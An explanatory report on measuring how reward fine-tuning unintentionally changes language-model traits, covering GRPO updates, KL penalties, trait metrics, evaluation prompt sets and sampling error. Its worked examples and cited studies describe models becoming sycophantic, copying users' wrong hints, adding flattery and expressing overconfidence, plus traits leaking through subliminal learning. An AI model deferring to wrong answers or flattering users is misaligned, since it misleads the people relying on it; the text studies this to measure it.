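# Measuring Unintended Trait Change During Reward Fine-Tuning of Language Models

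## Reward fine-tuning and what counts as an unrewarded trait

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure assigns each answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use reward fine-tuning to make models better at mathematics and programming, more helpful, or safer. The score measures only some traits of an answer, but training can change the others too. For example, rewarding only correct answers may make a model more deferential to its users or less willing to say "I don't know".

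### The model as a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, call this distribution a policy. A completion is a single answer drawn from it.

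Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how the standard language-model setting is simpler than the usual reinforcement learning problem. In the usual problem, an agent such as a thermostat acts many times, and each action changes the temperature it must respond to next. In the standard language-model setting, the prompt is the whole situation, the completion is the only action, and the reward is one number for the entire completion. The probability of the action is therefore the probability of the completion.

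### Where the reward comes from

One source of reward is human preference. People compare two completions to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. It can then score millions of completions without a person reading them.

The other source of reward is an automatic check, and this kind of reward is called verifiable. In *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers at Ai2 replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They applied it to about 30,000 prompts, which were school and competition math problems and instructions with constraints that a program can check.

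The two sources increasingly mix. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each medical prompt has its own rubric of positively or negatively weighted criteria, and a judge model decides whether the completion meets each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines judged and mechanically checkable criteria in one training loop.

### One GRPO update, with numbers

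GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores each completion against other completions to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 completions per question. Eight is now common, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) used eight throughout.

Suppose the model writes eight completions to one arithmetic problem and three are correct. Those three earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each completion's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

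- correct: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- wrong: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77

Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight when computing the variance, which gives advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. Training raises the probability of completions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

How far the probabilities move is easiest to see in a toy policy of the kind Soubki and colleagues built, with only 16 possible completions to the prompt, all equally likely at the start. Each completion has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. Because the eight advantages sum to zero, the update rule reduces to adding one eighth of the advantage, times a learning rate, to the logit of each sampled completion. If the eight samples are all different and the learning rate is 1 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), one update does this:

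| Completions | Advantage | Probability of each, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sampled, correct | +1.29 | 6.25% | 7.32% |
| 5 sampled, wrong | −0.77 | 6.25% | 5.65% |
| 8 not sampled | none | 6.25% | 6.23% |

A real network uses the same weights to produce every completion, rather than a separate logit for each. An update that makes one completion more likely therefore also tends to make similar completions more likely, both on this prompt and on prompts outside the training set.

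If all eight completions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With one correct completion in eight, that completion's advantage is +2.65, twice the figure above. Any other distinctive traits of a rare success on a hard problem get the same large push. Some variants of GRPO drop the division for this reason, but the model then learns less from those rare successes.

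### The KL penalty and checkpoints

Repeated often enough, such updates can pile the probability onto whatever scores best, including answers that score well only through a flaw in the reward. The usual brake is a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the current policy Π has moved from a reference policy Π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reward fine-tuning:

KL = average of log [Π(a|x) / Π_ref(a|x)], over completions a that Π gives to prompt x

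Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this quantity. A completion that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the average. A smaller β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04, but according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many GRPO implementations drop the term by setting β to zero.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts in any direction, but the limit it places on a given trait is loose. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a trait score that runs from 0 to 1 can shift by at most √(KL/2). Under this bound, a divergence of 0.02 allows a shift of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 or more allows any shift. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, policies that had moved further from the starting model usually had lower averages across the full set of evaluations, although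 in one comparison the policy with the largest divergence had the highest average.

Tracking these changes over time requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 evaluated its smaller model every 100 steps and released the checkpoint with the best math and instruction-following scores. Soubki and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every update so that they could account for each step of the change.

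### Traits and dispositions

A trait is a measurable property of a model's answers or internal activations. Soubki and colleagues write the trait score as s(x,a), which measures how much the completion a to prompt x shows the trait. The score might be 1 if the completion repeats the user's mistaken suggestion and 0 if not, or it might be the number of hedging phrases.

A score of this kind describes behaviour on one prompt, but people usually care about a disposition, meaning a tendency across situations. It is easy to infer a disposition wrongly from a single score. For example, a model that agrees with a user once may have reached the same answer independently. A model is sycophantic if, over many questions, its answers change when the user's suggestion changes. The same researchers define sycophancy this way in an experiment with hints in arithmetic questions.

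*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls such tendencies "propensities". It criticizes researchers for often reporting a single rate, which depends on the mixture of situations in the test, and for confusing tendency with skill. Reward fine-tuning makes this confusion likely, because a model that gets better at arithmetic will follow fewer wrong hints even if it is no less deferential.

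Their alternative places each model on a scale and gives each task a range on that scale where success is likely. For example, a model might choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, so a reckless model fails by choosing the 1% chance and an over-cautious one fails by taking the $10. The team pushed six families of models towards one end of the scale or the other, using tasks easy enough that lack of skill would not explain failure. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. This is good evidence that a disposition can be more than a summary of one test, though a tendency that researchers induce on purpose may be more uniform than one that training produces by accident.

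### Three meanings of "unrewarded"

People call a trait unrewarded when it does not appear in the reward formula, when it has no causal effect on the reward, or when it is uncorrelated with the reward among the model's completions. A trait can meet one of these definitions without meeting all three, and a lot of confusion about side effects comes from switching between them.

A trait's absence from the reward formula is the easiest to establish. For example, a check that compares the final number with the right answer contains nothing about politeness. Rubrics require checking each prompt, because a trait may be a criterion for one prompt and not for the next. For a learned reward model, the test is almost uninformative because the formula is a neural network with no labelled terms, so almost every trait counts as absent.

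A trait has a causal effect on reward if changing the trait in a completion, and nothing else, would change the reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) defines this effect as the average of R(x, a with the trait) − R(x, a without it). Such edits are hard to make because a language model that rewrites a text for one attribute tends to tidy up others. *RATE* therefore rewrites each completion twice, first changing the trait and then changing it back, and compares the two rewritten versions so that the tidying affects both.

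They tested the method on film reviews after adding typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. Comparing average rewards made an opening vowel seem to lower the reward. The double rewrite put its effect near zero, which is surely right. Applied to real reward models, the method also suggested that much of the well-known bias towards long answers may be correlation. But the effect of length depends on the reward model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, padded correct answers to mathematics problems and found that an older reward model scored the padded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower.

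A trait's correlation with reward is measured over the completions the policy produces. Soubki and colleagues built a toy case in which a hidden quality determines the chance of reward and also makes a trait more or less common. The trait itself has no effect on reward, but it still rose during training when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative. They call this effect trait hitchhiking. Under GRPO, the correlation among completions to the same prompt matters most, because the advantage subtracts the prompt's average reward. If a trait appears in every completion to easy prompts and in none to hard prompts, it will correlate with reward across the data set, but the update can't select for it because it doesn't vary among completions to the same prompt. The correlation can also change as the policy changes.

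Hedging under a learned reward model is absent from the formula but fails the other two tests. It has a causal effect on the reward, as an experiment by Fein and colleagues shows. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers in question-and-answer pairs, without changing the answers themselves. When the correct answer carried the hedge, five reward models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Some preference for a plain correct answer is reasonable, but all five also favoured a wrong answer without the hedge over the same wrong answer with it.

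Hedging will normally correlate with lower reward, unless hedged completions have some other merit large enough to offset the loss. This is an inference, since the team scored answers they had constructed, not answers sampled from a policy in training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides earlier support, tracing the exaggerated confidence that models express after preference training to reward models that favour high stated confidence regardless of answer quality.

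If an exact check of the final answer replaces the reward model, the same trait falls into a different category. Hedging no longer has a causal effect on the reward, because the check ignores it. But suppose that in the group of eight above, one of the three correct completions hedges and four of the five wrong ones do. The five hedged completions then have an average advantage of −0.36, and the three unhedged ones +0.60. The update makes hedging rarer, even though no rule penalizes it.

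It is simplest to call a trait "unrewarded" when it does not appear in the reward formula, and to measure any causal link or correlation between the trait and the reward separately. The *Tulu 3* results show why both are worth measuring. Training on the mechanical checks raised the scores of Ai2's smaller model from 84.3 to 87.6 on school mathematics and from 81.1 to 82.4 on instruction following. Its average on six safety tests, which were not part of the reward, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The reward, the choice of checkpoint, or chance could have caused that fall, and two scores are not enough to tell which.

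## The three quantities to track: expected reward, trait level and action probability

To track how a trait changes during training, researchers can record three numbers at every checkpoint: the reward the policy earns, how strongly its completions show the trait, and how often it takes one specific action that expresses the trait. Scores from only before and after training show little about how the trait changed.

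### Definitions, and the prompts behind each average

At checkpoint t, the policy gives completion a to prompt x with probability Π_t(a|x). Multiplying each completion's reward r(x,a) by its probability and adding up over all completions gives the average reward on that prompt. The expected reward R_t is the mean of these values over a stated set of prompts. The trait level T_t follows the same recipe with the trait score s(x,a):

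R_t = mean over the stated prompts x of Σ_a Π_t(a|x) r(x,a)

T_t = mean over the fixed evaluation prompts x of Σ_a Π_t(a|x) s(x,a)

The trait-action probability replaces the score with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the completion gives the user's wrong answer as its own. For a single prompt it is

p_t(x) = sum of Π_t(a|x) over the completions a that take the action

and P_t is the mean of p_t(x) over the fixed evaluation prompts. If the trait score is 1 for completions that take the action and 0 for all others, P_t and T_t are the same number. With any other score they can move apart.

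T_t and P_t use the same prompts at every checkpoint, so a change in either comes from the model, not the questions. R_t is measured less consistently. Training software already logs the reward on each batch, and many published reward curves just plot that log. In the math runs of Soubki and colleagues, for instance, each point is the share of correct answers among 256 completions sampled just before an update. The average rose from 16.3% over the first three batches to 62.9% over the last three. The team notes that this is not held-out accuracy, because the questions come from the training set and change with every batch.

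Expected reward can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. For example, a model that always copies the user's suggested answer would have an expected reward of 0.9 on training prompts where 90% of the suggestions are right, but 0 on evaluation prompts where every suggestion is wrong.

### Enumerating, sampling and reading probabilities

Exact enumeration works only when there are few possible completions. The toy policy of Soubki and colleagues has 512 prompts with 16 completions each, so a program can add up all 8,192 terms. No program can do this for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of just 16 tokens.

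The usual substitute is to sample completions, score each one and take the mean. The scorer can be a simple rule, such as a program that finds the option letter in an answer, or another language model. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) used a language model to track the opinions that models express during training. The researchers sampled five answers from each checkpoint to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. The researchers used the probability it gave to each label, so one answer could count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

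Other scorers rate a trait directly. In *PERSONA* (2026), three judge models from different companies scored personality traits from 0 to 100. Their scores for the strongest setting of one trait were close, at 95.5, 96.1 and 96.8, though scores so near the top of the scale have little room to differ.

The measured trait level depends on the sampling settings. Bhatia and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. For example, it changes probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens to 88% and 12%. Soubki and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A trait level measured at 0.7 fairly describes a model that people will use at 0.7, but not the policy that training adjusted.

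If the action shows up in a known word or phrase, researchers can read its probability from the network instead of sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three measures in its study of how often prompts draw out dangerous information. Computing the probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single pass through the network but misses every other way of conveying the same content. Computing the probability of a key word, given the start of the sentence, also takes a single pass but assumes that the sentence has already begun that way. Repeated sampling comes closest to the quantity of interest but takes the most compute.

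Reading only the first token can give badly wrong results. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. For instruction-tuned models the two often disagreed, especially on sensitive questions that models tend to refuse. This is probably because a refusal starts with a word like "I" or "Sorry", so the ranking of A, B, C and D depends on the small probability left over.

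It therefore helps to check how much of the probability the chosen tokens capture. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models that label patients HIGH or LOW risk. It added up the probabilities of spelling variants such as "HIGH", "High" and "high", and the variants of the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on every prompt. When the tokens capture this much, the shortcut can be accurate. *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (2026) asked seven models how much energy a given weight of food contains. The median share of probability captured ranged from 94.3% to 100% across the models. The study also measured how strongly the estimates respond to weight, and the results from token probabilities and sampled answers differed by less than 0.05.

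Access to token probabilities is also limited. According to *MORABLES* (2025), several hosted models, including Claude 3.5 and Gemini Flash 2.0, did not provide them. A team that trains its own model has them, but if the model reasons at length before answering, the answer's probability depends on that reasoning, so the team must sample the reasoning first.

### Two prompts, four answers, two checkpoints

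Suppose two arithmetic prompts each include a wrong suggestion from the user. The model can respond in four ways: correct the user plainly, correct the user with flattery ("Great attempt, you're so close!"), adopt the user's answer, or make a different mistake. The reward is 1 for a correct result. The trait is deference, scored 0.5 for flattery and 1 for adopting the wrong answer. The named action is adopting the wrong answer.

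| Answer | Reward | Trait score | Named action? | Prompt 1, before → after | Prompt 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 1 | 0 | no | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Flattering correction | 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.10 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.40 |
| Adopts user's answer | 0 | 1 | yes | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| Different mistake | 0 | 0 | no | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.05 |

At the earlier checkpoint, the expected reward is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70 on the first prompt and 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 on the second, so R is 0.50. The trait level is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.25 on the first prompt and 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.45 on the second, so T is 0.35. The trait-action probability is the mean of 0.20 and 0.40, or 0.30. The same sums for the later checkpoint give:

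| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward R | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Trait level T | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Trait-action probability P | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The model's graded deference score rose, but the model adopts wrong answers exactly as often as before. Both results are correct, because flattery rose from 10% to 45% of answers and only the graded score includes flattery.

The size of the rise in T depends on how bad we judge flattery to be. If flattery had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, T would rise by 7 percentage points instead of 17.5. A graded score picks up mild forms of a trait, but its units are partly arbitrary. The probability of a named action has a plain meaning but misses everything short of that action. Reporting both avoids having to choose.

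### Telling deference from coincidence

A model can also land on the user's wrong answer by accident. To separate such accidents from deference, Soubki and colleagues ask each multiple-choice question twice, with two different wrong hints and no other change. They then compare how often the model picks one particular wrong option:

D_t = mean over questions of [probability of picking h when the hint is h − probability of picking h when the hint is h′]

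Here h is the original wrong hint and h′ is the alternative. Both terms measure how often the model answers h. If the second term instead measured how often the model answers h′, a model that copied every hint would score 1 − 1 = 0.

One of their example questions is (36 + 22) × 6, with the right answer, 348, as option D. If the two wrong hints are A and B, different kinds of model would give these results:

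| Model | Picks A when the hint is A | Picks A when the hint is B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always answers A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always answers correctly | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always copies the hint | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Copies 40% of the time, otherwise guesses | 55% | 15% | 0.40 |

Guessing cancels out because guesses don't depend on the hint. In the last row, simple agreement with the wrong hint would be 55%, while D_t gives the true copying rate of 40%. A model that avoided whatever the user suggested would have a negative D_t.

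D_t still depends on skill as well as deference, since a model that copies the hint only when stuck will have a lower D_t as its arithmetic improves. It also depends on answer format. The team counts an answer with no readable option letter as zero in both versions, so a model that copies every hint but writes a readable answer only half the time has a D_t of 0.5. Unreadable answers also earn no reward, so training will tend to make answers more readable, which alone could raise D_t. Reporting the share of readable answers at each checkpoint would reveal this.

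### Trait probabilities during a training run

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tracked traits during training by measuring token probabilities. In subliminal learning, a "student" model trained on text from a "teacher" model picks up one of the teacher's traits, even though the text never mentions it. The team told the teacher that it loved a particular animal, such as dragons, and had it write number sequences or solutions to math problems. They removed any examples that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a student on the rest. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to imitate given text and receives no reward, so the experiments provide no evidence about how rewards affect traits. However, the measurement problems they exposed can arise in any kind of training.

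At fixed checkpoints the team put 50 probe prompts to the student, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and computed

P(trait) = mean over the 50 prompts of Σ_v P(v | prompt)

where v runs over spellings of the animal's name, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If a spelling takes several tokens, P(v | prompt) is the product of their probabilities. Repeating the measurement on the same checkpoint gives the same number, because no sampling is involved. The measure does count only replies that open with the animal's name, however. "My favorite animal is the dragon" adds nothing to it, so a student that merely learned to answer in single words could seem to have gained a preference.

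The method also needs a trait with a short, known wording. When the teacher wrote its solutions in French, the team had to sample answers to 100 English questions and run a language classifier on them.

The curves were often far from smooth. Some traits spiked and then fell back, and others moved the opposite way from the teacher's preference. Measuring only the final checkpoint would have missed the spikes, so the team reported the mean over all checkpoints. The full curve is more informative than either summary, because the mean blends early and late values. In the French experiment, the share of French answers rose from 5.5% to over 90% within 100 steps, but the mean over the run was 74.6%.

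Traits also changed in control runs, where the teacher had no animal preference. In the most striking case, a student based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was trained on math solutions from a teacher that preferred dogs, but its probability of naming a dog fell from 19.9% to 2.1%. It fell to 11.0% in the control run, so half of the drop occurred without any preference in the teacher. Across 40 combinations of model and animal, traits with a higher starting probability fluctuated more in the control runs (a correlation of 0.83). The correlation was 0.87 across 60 combinations trained on number sequences.

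### Drift magnitude and drift time

Bhatia and colleagues summarize a curve with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the trait level between two checkpoints, here the start and end of a training phase:

M = T_end − T_start

Drift time measures how early the change happened. It is the number of steps the curve takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point, divided by the total number of steps.

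Suppose a trait level is 0.20, 0.45, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.50 at steps 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000, and the confidence interval around the peak runs from 0.56 to 0.64. The curve enters that interval at step 500, so the drift time is 0.5. The drift magnitude is 0.30, although the trait level rose by 0.40 before falling. A trait that rose and then returned to its starting level would have a drift magnitude of zero.

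Drift time means little when a stance's probability barely changes, because the peak of a nearly flat curve can fall anywhere. In the team's preference-training runs, two stances whose probabilities changed by less than 0.005 had drift times of 0.14 and 0.42. Drift time also depends on the measurement setup. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval, which can make the same change appear slower, and widely spaced checkpoints make the timing less precise.

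A single trait score can also hide movement between categories. One of their runs used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On immigration, the support stance rose by only 0.02, while neutral fell by 0.12 and opposition rose by 0.10, so tracking support alone would have missed most of the change.

### Percentage points or log-odds

A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes a rare action five times as common. The log-odds of an action with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The first rise multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by only 1.17, so the first is a much larger change in log-odds. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, prefer the odds scale for comparing what makes models take unsanctioned actions. On that scale,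 going from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% is about the same change, because each roughly doubles the odds.

Percentage points and odds ratios can rank the same results differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how instructions at the start of a conversation change behaviour. The rate of asking for clarification was 47.4% under instructions to do so and 32.3% under other instructions. That was their largest gap in percentage points, but the odds were only 1.89 times as high. Instructions to put higher-ranking orders first raised the rate of doing so from 1.32% to 9.12%. That gap was about half as many points, but the odds were 7.48 times as high.

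Log-odds are a better measure than percentage points of how hard training pushed on a behaviour. In the toy policy, raising one completion's logit by 0.5 and leaving the others alone raises its log-odds by exactly 0.5, whatever its starting probability. The same push produces only a small change in percentage points if the completion is rare. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) used log-odds for moral judgements because the probability of "acceptable" was below 10% in 59% of its examples.

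The scale also matters for the finding that common traits are less stable. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a 20% probability by about 1.6 points and a 1% probability by about 0.1. Common traits would therefore fluctuate more in percentage points even if all traits were equally unstable in log-odds. In the control run described above, Qwen2.5-3B's probability for dogs fell by 8.9 points, from 19.9% to 11.0%, and its probability for pandas rose by 0.9 points, from 0.9% to 1.8%. Both changes have a size of about 0.7 in log-odds, because the odds of naming a dog halved and the odds of naming a panda doubled.

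Percentage points are better than log-odds for judging consequences. An action that goes from 1 in 100,000 answers to 1 in 10,000 has ten times the odds, but adds only nine cases per 100,000 answers. Log-odds estimates are also unreliable when the probability is near 0 or 1. They are undefined if the action never appears in the sample, and if it appears once in 1,000 completions at one checkpoint and twice at the next, a single completion has doubled the estimated odds. Jones and colleagues reported both logarithmic and absolute errors for their forecasts, because logarithmic error reveals misses on small probabilities and absolute error reveals misses on large ones.

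### The spread between prompts

In the worked example, the average trait-action probability stayed at 0.30 only because it fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on the first prompt and rose from 0.40 to 0.45 on the second. Averaging the log-odds instead doesn't solve this. That average falls slightly, by 0.07, because a five-point change in probability changes the log-odds more at the lower probability.

An average also can't distinguish a weak tendency across all prompts from a strong one on a few. Suppose one policy takes a harmful action with 1% probability on each of 100 prompts, while another takes it every time on one prompt and never on the rest. P_t is 1% for both. If each policy answers every prompt once, the first has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once, and the second is certain to.

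Jones and colleagues call the probability for a single prompt its elicitation probability. They found that many prompts had probabilities above zero but below 1%, and that much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. So in addition to the average, they considered the highest probability in a set of prompts and the fraction of prompts above a chosen threshold. Both are easy to compute at each checkpoint once p_t(x) is known.

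The spread also affects what training can do next, because GRPO can select for a trait only if it varies among completions to the same prompt. A trait level of 50% leaves plenty of variation to select on if every training prompt elicits the trait half the time, but none if half the prompts always elicit it and the other half never do.

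## Fixed evaluation prompts: how to build the set and how far to trust it

The evaluation prompts stay fixed so that any change in the trait level comes from the model. The completions have to be new at each checkpoint, because training changes how likely the model is to give each one. Rescoring answers saved from the first checkpoint would show no change, since a saved answer stays just as sycophantic as it was.

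### Building the set

Soubki and colleagues generated their arithmetic questions with a program and trained on new questions at every update. For evaluation, they ran the program with a separate random seed, the number that determines its random choices, to make a bank of 2,048 questions. They tested every checkpoint on the first 512. Each question kept the same answer options and two wrong hints throughout.

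A separate seed doesn't guarantee that the training and evaluation sets have no expressions in common. This program can produce about 62,000 different expressions, and each run trained on 1,600 questions, so around 13 of the 512 evaluation expressions probably appeared in training too. The overlap hardly matters for a test of hint-following, since the options and hints would usually differ, but duplicates are easy to remove.

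The hints also differed in wording, with five templates in training, such as "My guess is B", and three others in evaluation, such as "A user has proposed B". If evaluation had reused the training templates, a model that had only learned to copy the letter after "My guess is" would have looked generally deferential. The new wording rules out that explanation, although the test still covers only four-option arithmetic.

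Researchers who search for traits worth tracking need one set of questions for the search and another for the measurement. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked features of the network's internal activations. They used 150 questions to find the ten features most strongly correlated with reward, another 150 to check those correlations, and 500 more to measure how the features changed during training. All ten correlations were weaker on the second set. The average of the five positive correlations fell from 0.26 to 0.23, and the average of the five negative ones went from −0.38 to −0.36. Some weakening is normal, because the strongest correlations found in a search are usually strong partly by chance.

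Kaplan (2026) reports a similar case involving behaviour in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained small open models on subtly harmful medical advice, using supervised fine-tuning without any reward. In a preliminary run, one model became about 18 percentage points less likely to turn down resources it didn't need. Kaplan chose this trait for further study because of that drop, then wrote new questions for it and measured a drop of 12 points on them.

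He also checked each question against written criteria. For example, no reasonable reviewer should dispute which answer is the good one, and a chat question must not ask for something impossible in a chat, such as sending an email, because the model's answer would then reflect its lack of tools.

The sampling settings must also stay fixed. Soubki and colleagues capped answers at 16 tokens and specified every setting explicitly so that no model would use its own defaults. Even the hardware can matter. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances.

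Fixed settings can still favour one checkpoint over another. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models scored substantially lower with the official chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's, than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reward training only brought it up to the score it had reached without the template before that training. Testing the first checkpoint with and without the template would reveal this.

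### Sampling error

Let p(x) be the probability that an answer to prompt x shows the trait. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a single yes-or-no score into two parts:

total variance = variance of p(x) between prompts + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) within prompts

The first part exists because some prompts elicit the trait more than others, and the second because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With N prompts and K answers to each, the standard error (SE) of the trait level is

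SE² = between-prompt variance / N + within-prompt variance / (N × K)

Suppose the trait appears in 10% of answers to half of the prompts and in 50% of answers to the other half. The trait level is 30%, the between-prompt variance is 0.04 and the within-prompt variance is 0.17. For 512 prompts with two answers each, the squared standard error is 0.04/512 + 0.17/1,024, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points and the 95% margin is ±3.1 points.

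Treating the 1,024 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is right only if every prompt elicited the trait 30% of the time. If 30% of the prompts always elicited it and the rest never did, the second answer to each prompt would add no information, and the standard error would be 2.0 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by resampling whole prompts instead of single answers. Answers to rewordings of one question can also be correlated. Kaplan used six versions of each question, and the correlation between them multiplied the variance of his comparisons by up to three.

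Reusing the prompts makes comparisons between checkpoints sharper. If training shifts p(x) by the same small amount on every prompt, the between-prompt part cancels when we subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's. In the example above, the 95% margins for the change would be:

| | 2 answers per prompt | 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts at each checkpoint | ±4.3 points | ±2.9 points |
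| Same prompts at both | ±3.6 points | ±1.6 points |

Reusing the same prompts helps most when there are many answers per prompt, because extra answers reduce only the variance within prompts. Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis uses one answer per problem and ignores that both models answered the same problems, two models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. With paired analysis and many answers per problem, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

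In real training, scores change more on some prompts than on others, so the cancellation is incomplete. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to subtract the earlier checkpoint's average score from the later one's for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of the 512 differences by √512. The resulting standard error includes both sources of error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the calculation to more than two models, so it would also suit a run with many checkpoints.

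A smooth training curve is weaker evidence than it looks. As Wang points out, a curve measured on one set of questions shows only within-prompt noise. Error from the choice of questions is shared by all its points, so it doesn't make the curve jagged.

Wang also shows that averaging neighbouring checkpoints can make a difference easier to detect. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, the difference was 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. However, averaging makes it harder to tell when a change happened.

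A report of "no change" means little unless it also gives the size of change the test could have missed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the change a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time. In the example, that is 5.1 points with two answers to each of the same 512 prompts. He also sampled every model twice and compared it with itself. On one trait, 2 of 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is what chance predicts at the 5% level.

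Researchers who track many traits will get more false alarms. Testing 15 traits after each of 20 updates makes 300 comparisons, and about 15 would be significant at the 5% level even if nothing had changed. *evalci* can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Behaviours that never appear in the sample

If a behaviour appears in none of 1,024 answers, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better approach is to ask how common the behaviour could be and still have a 5% chance of never appearing:

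(1 − p)^1,024 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1,024 ≈ 0.29%

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that answers a million similar prompts would show the behaviour about 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the 1,024 answers are independent. If the two answers to each prompt always agreed, there would be only 512 independent observations, and the bound would be about 0.6%.

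Even if the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of this size would miss the behaviour 36% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers with no cases. Comparing two rare rates also takes many answers. Kaplan calculates that telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Published rates of broad misalignment in open models after narrow fine-tuning are often below 1%, and one well-known evaluation of this misalignment uses only eight questions.

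### Variation between training runs

More prompts give a more precise measurement of one training run. They don't show what would have happened with another random seed, which changes things like the order of the training data and the answers sampled during training.

Differences between training seeds can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with five seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Stability in one trait doesn't imply stability in another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three seeds all produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy varied so much that the researchers estimated they would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect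 a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a difference of 3.2.

For internal measurements, Kaplan found that resampling the test prompts changed the readings by 1 to 3% of the full effect of harmful training, while changing the training seed changed some of them by about 20%. Error bars based only on the prompts would therefore have been far too narrow.

Suppose the final trait level varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 2.9 points, however many prompts we use. Because the spread must also be estimated from those three runs, the 95% margin is about ±12 points. Soubki and colleagues trained three seeds per condition. That was enough for their main contrast, in which some models followed almost every wrong hint and others almost none, but it would not be enough to detect a subtle effect.

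### Errors by automated judges

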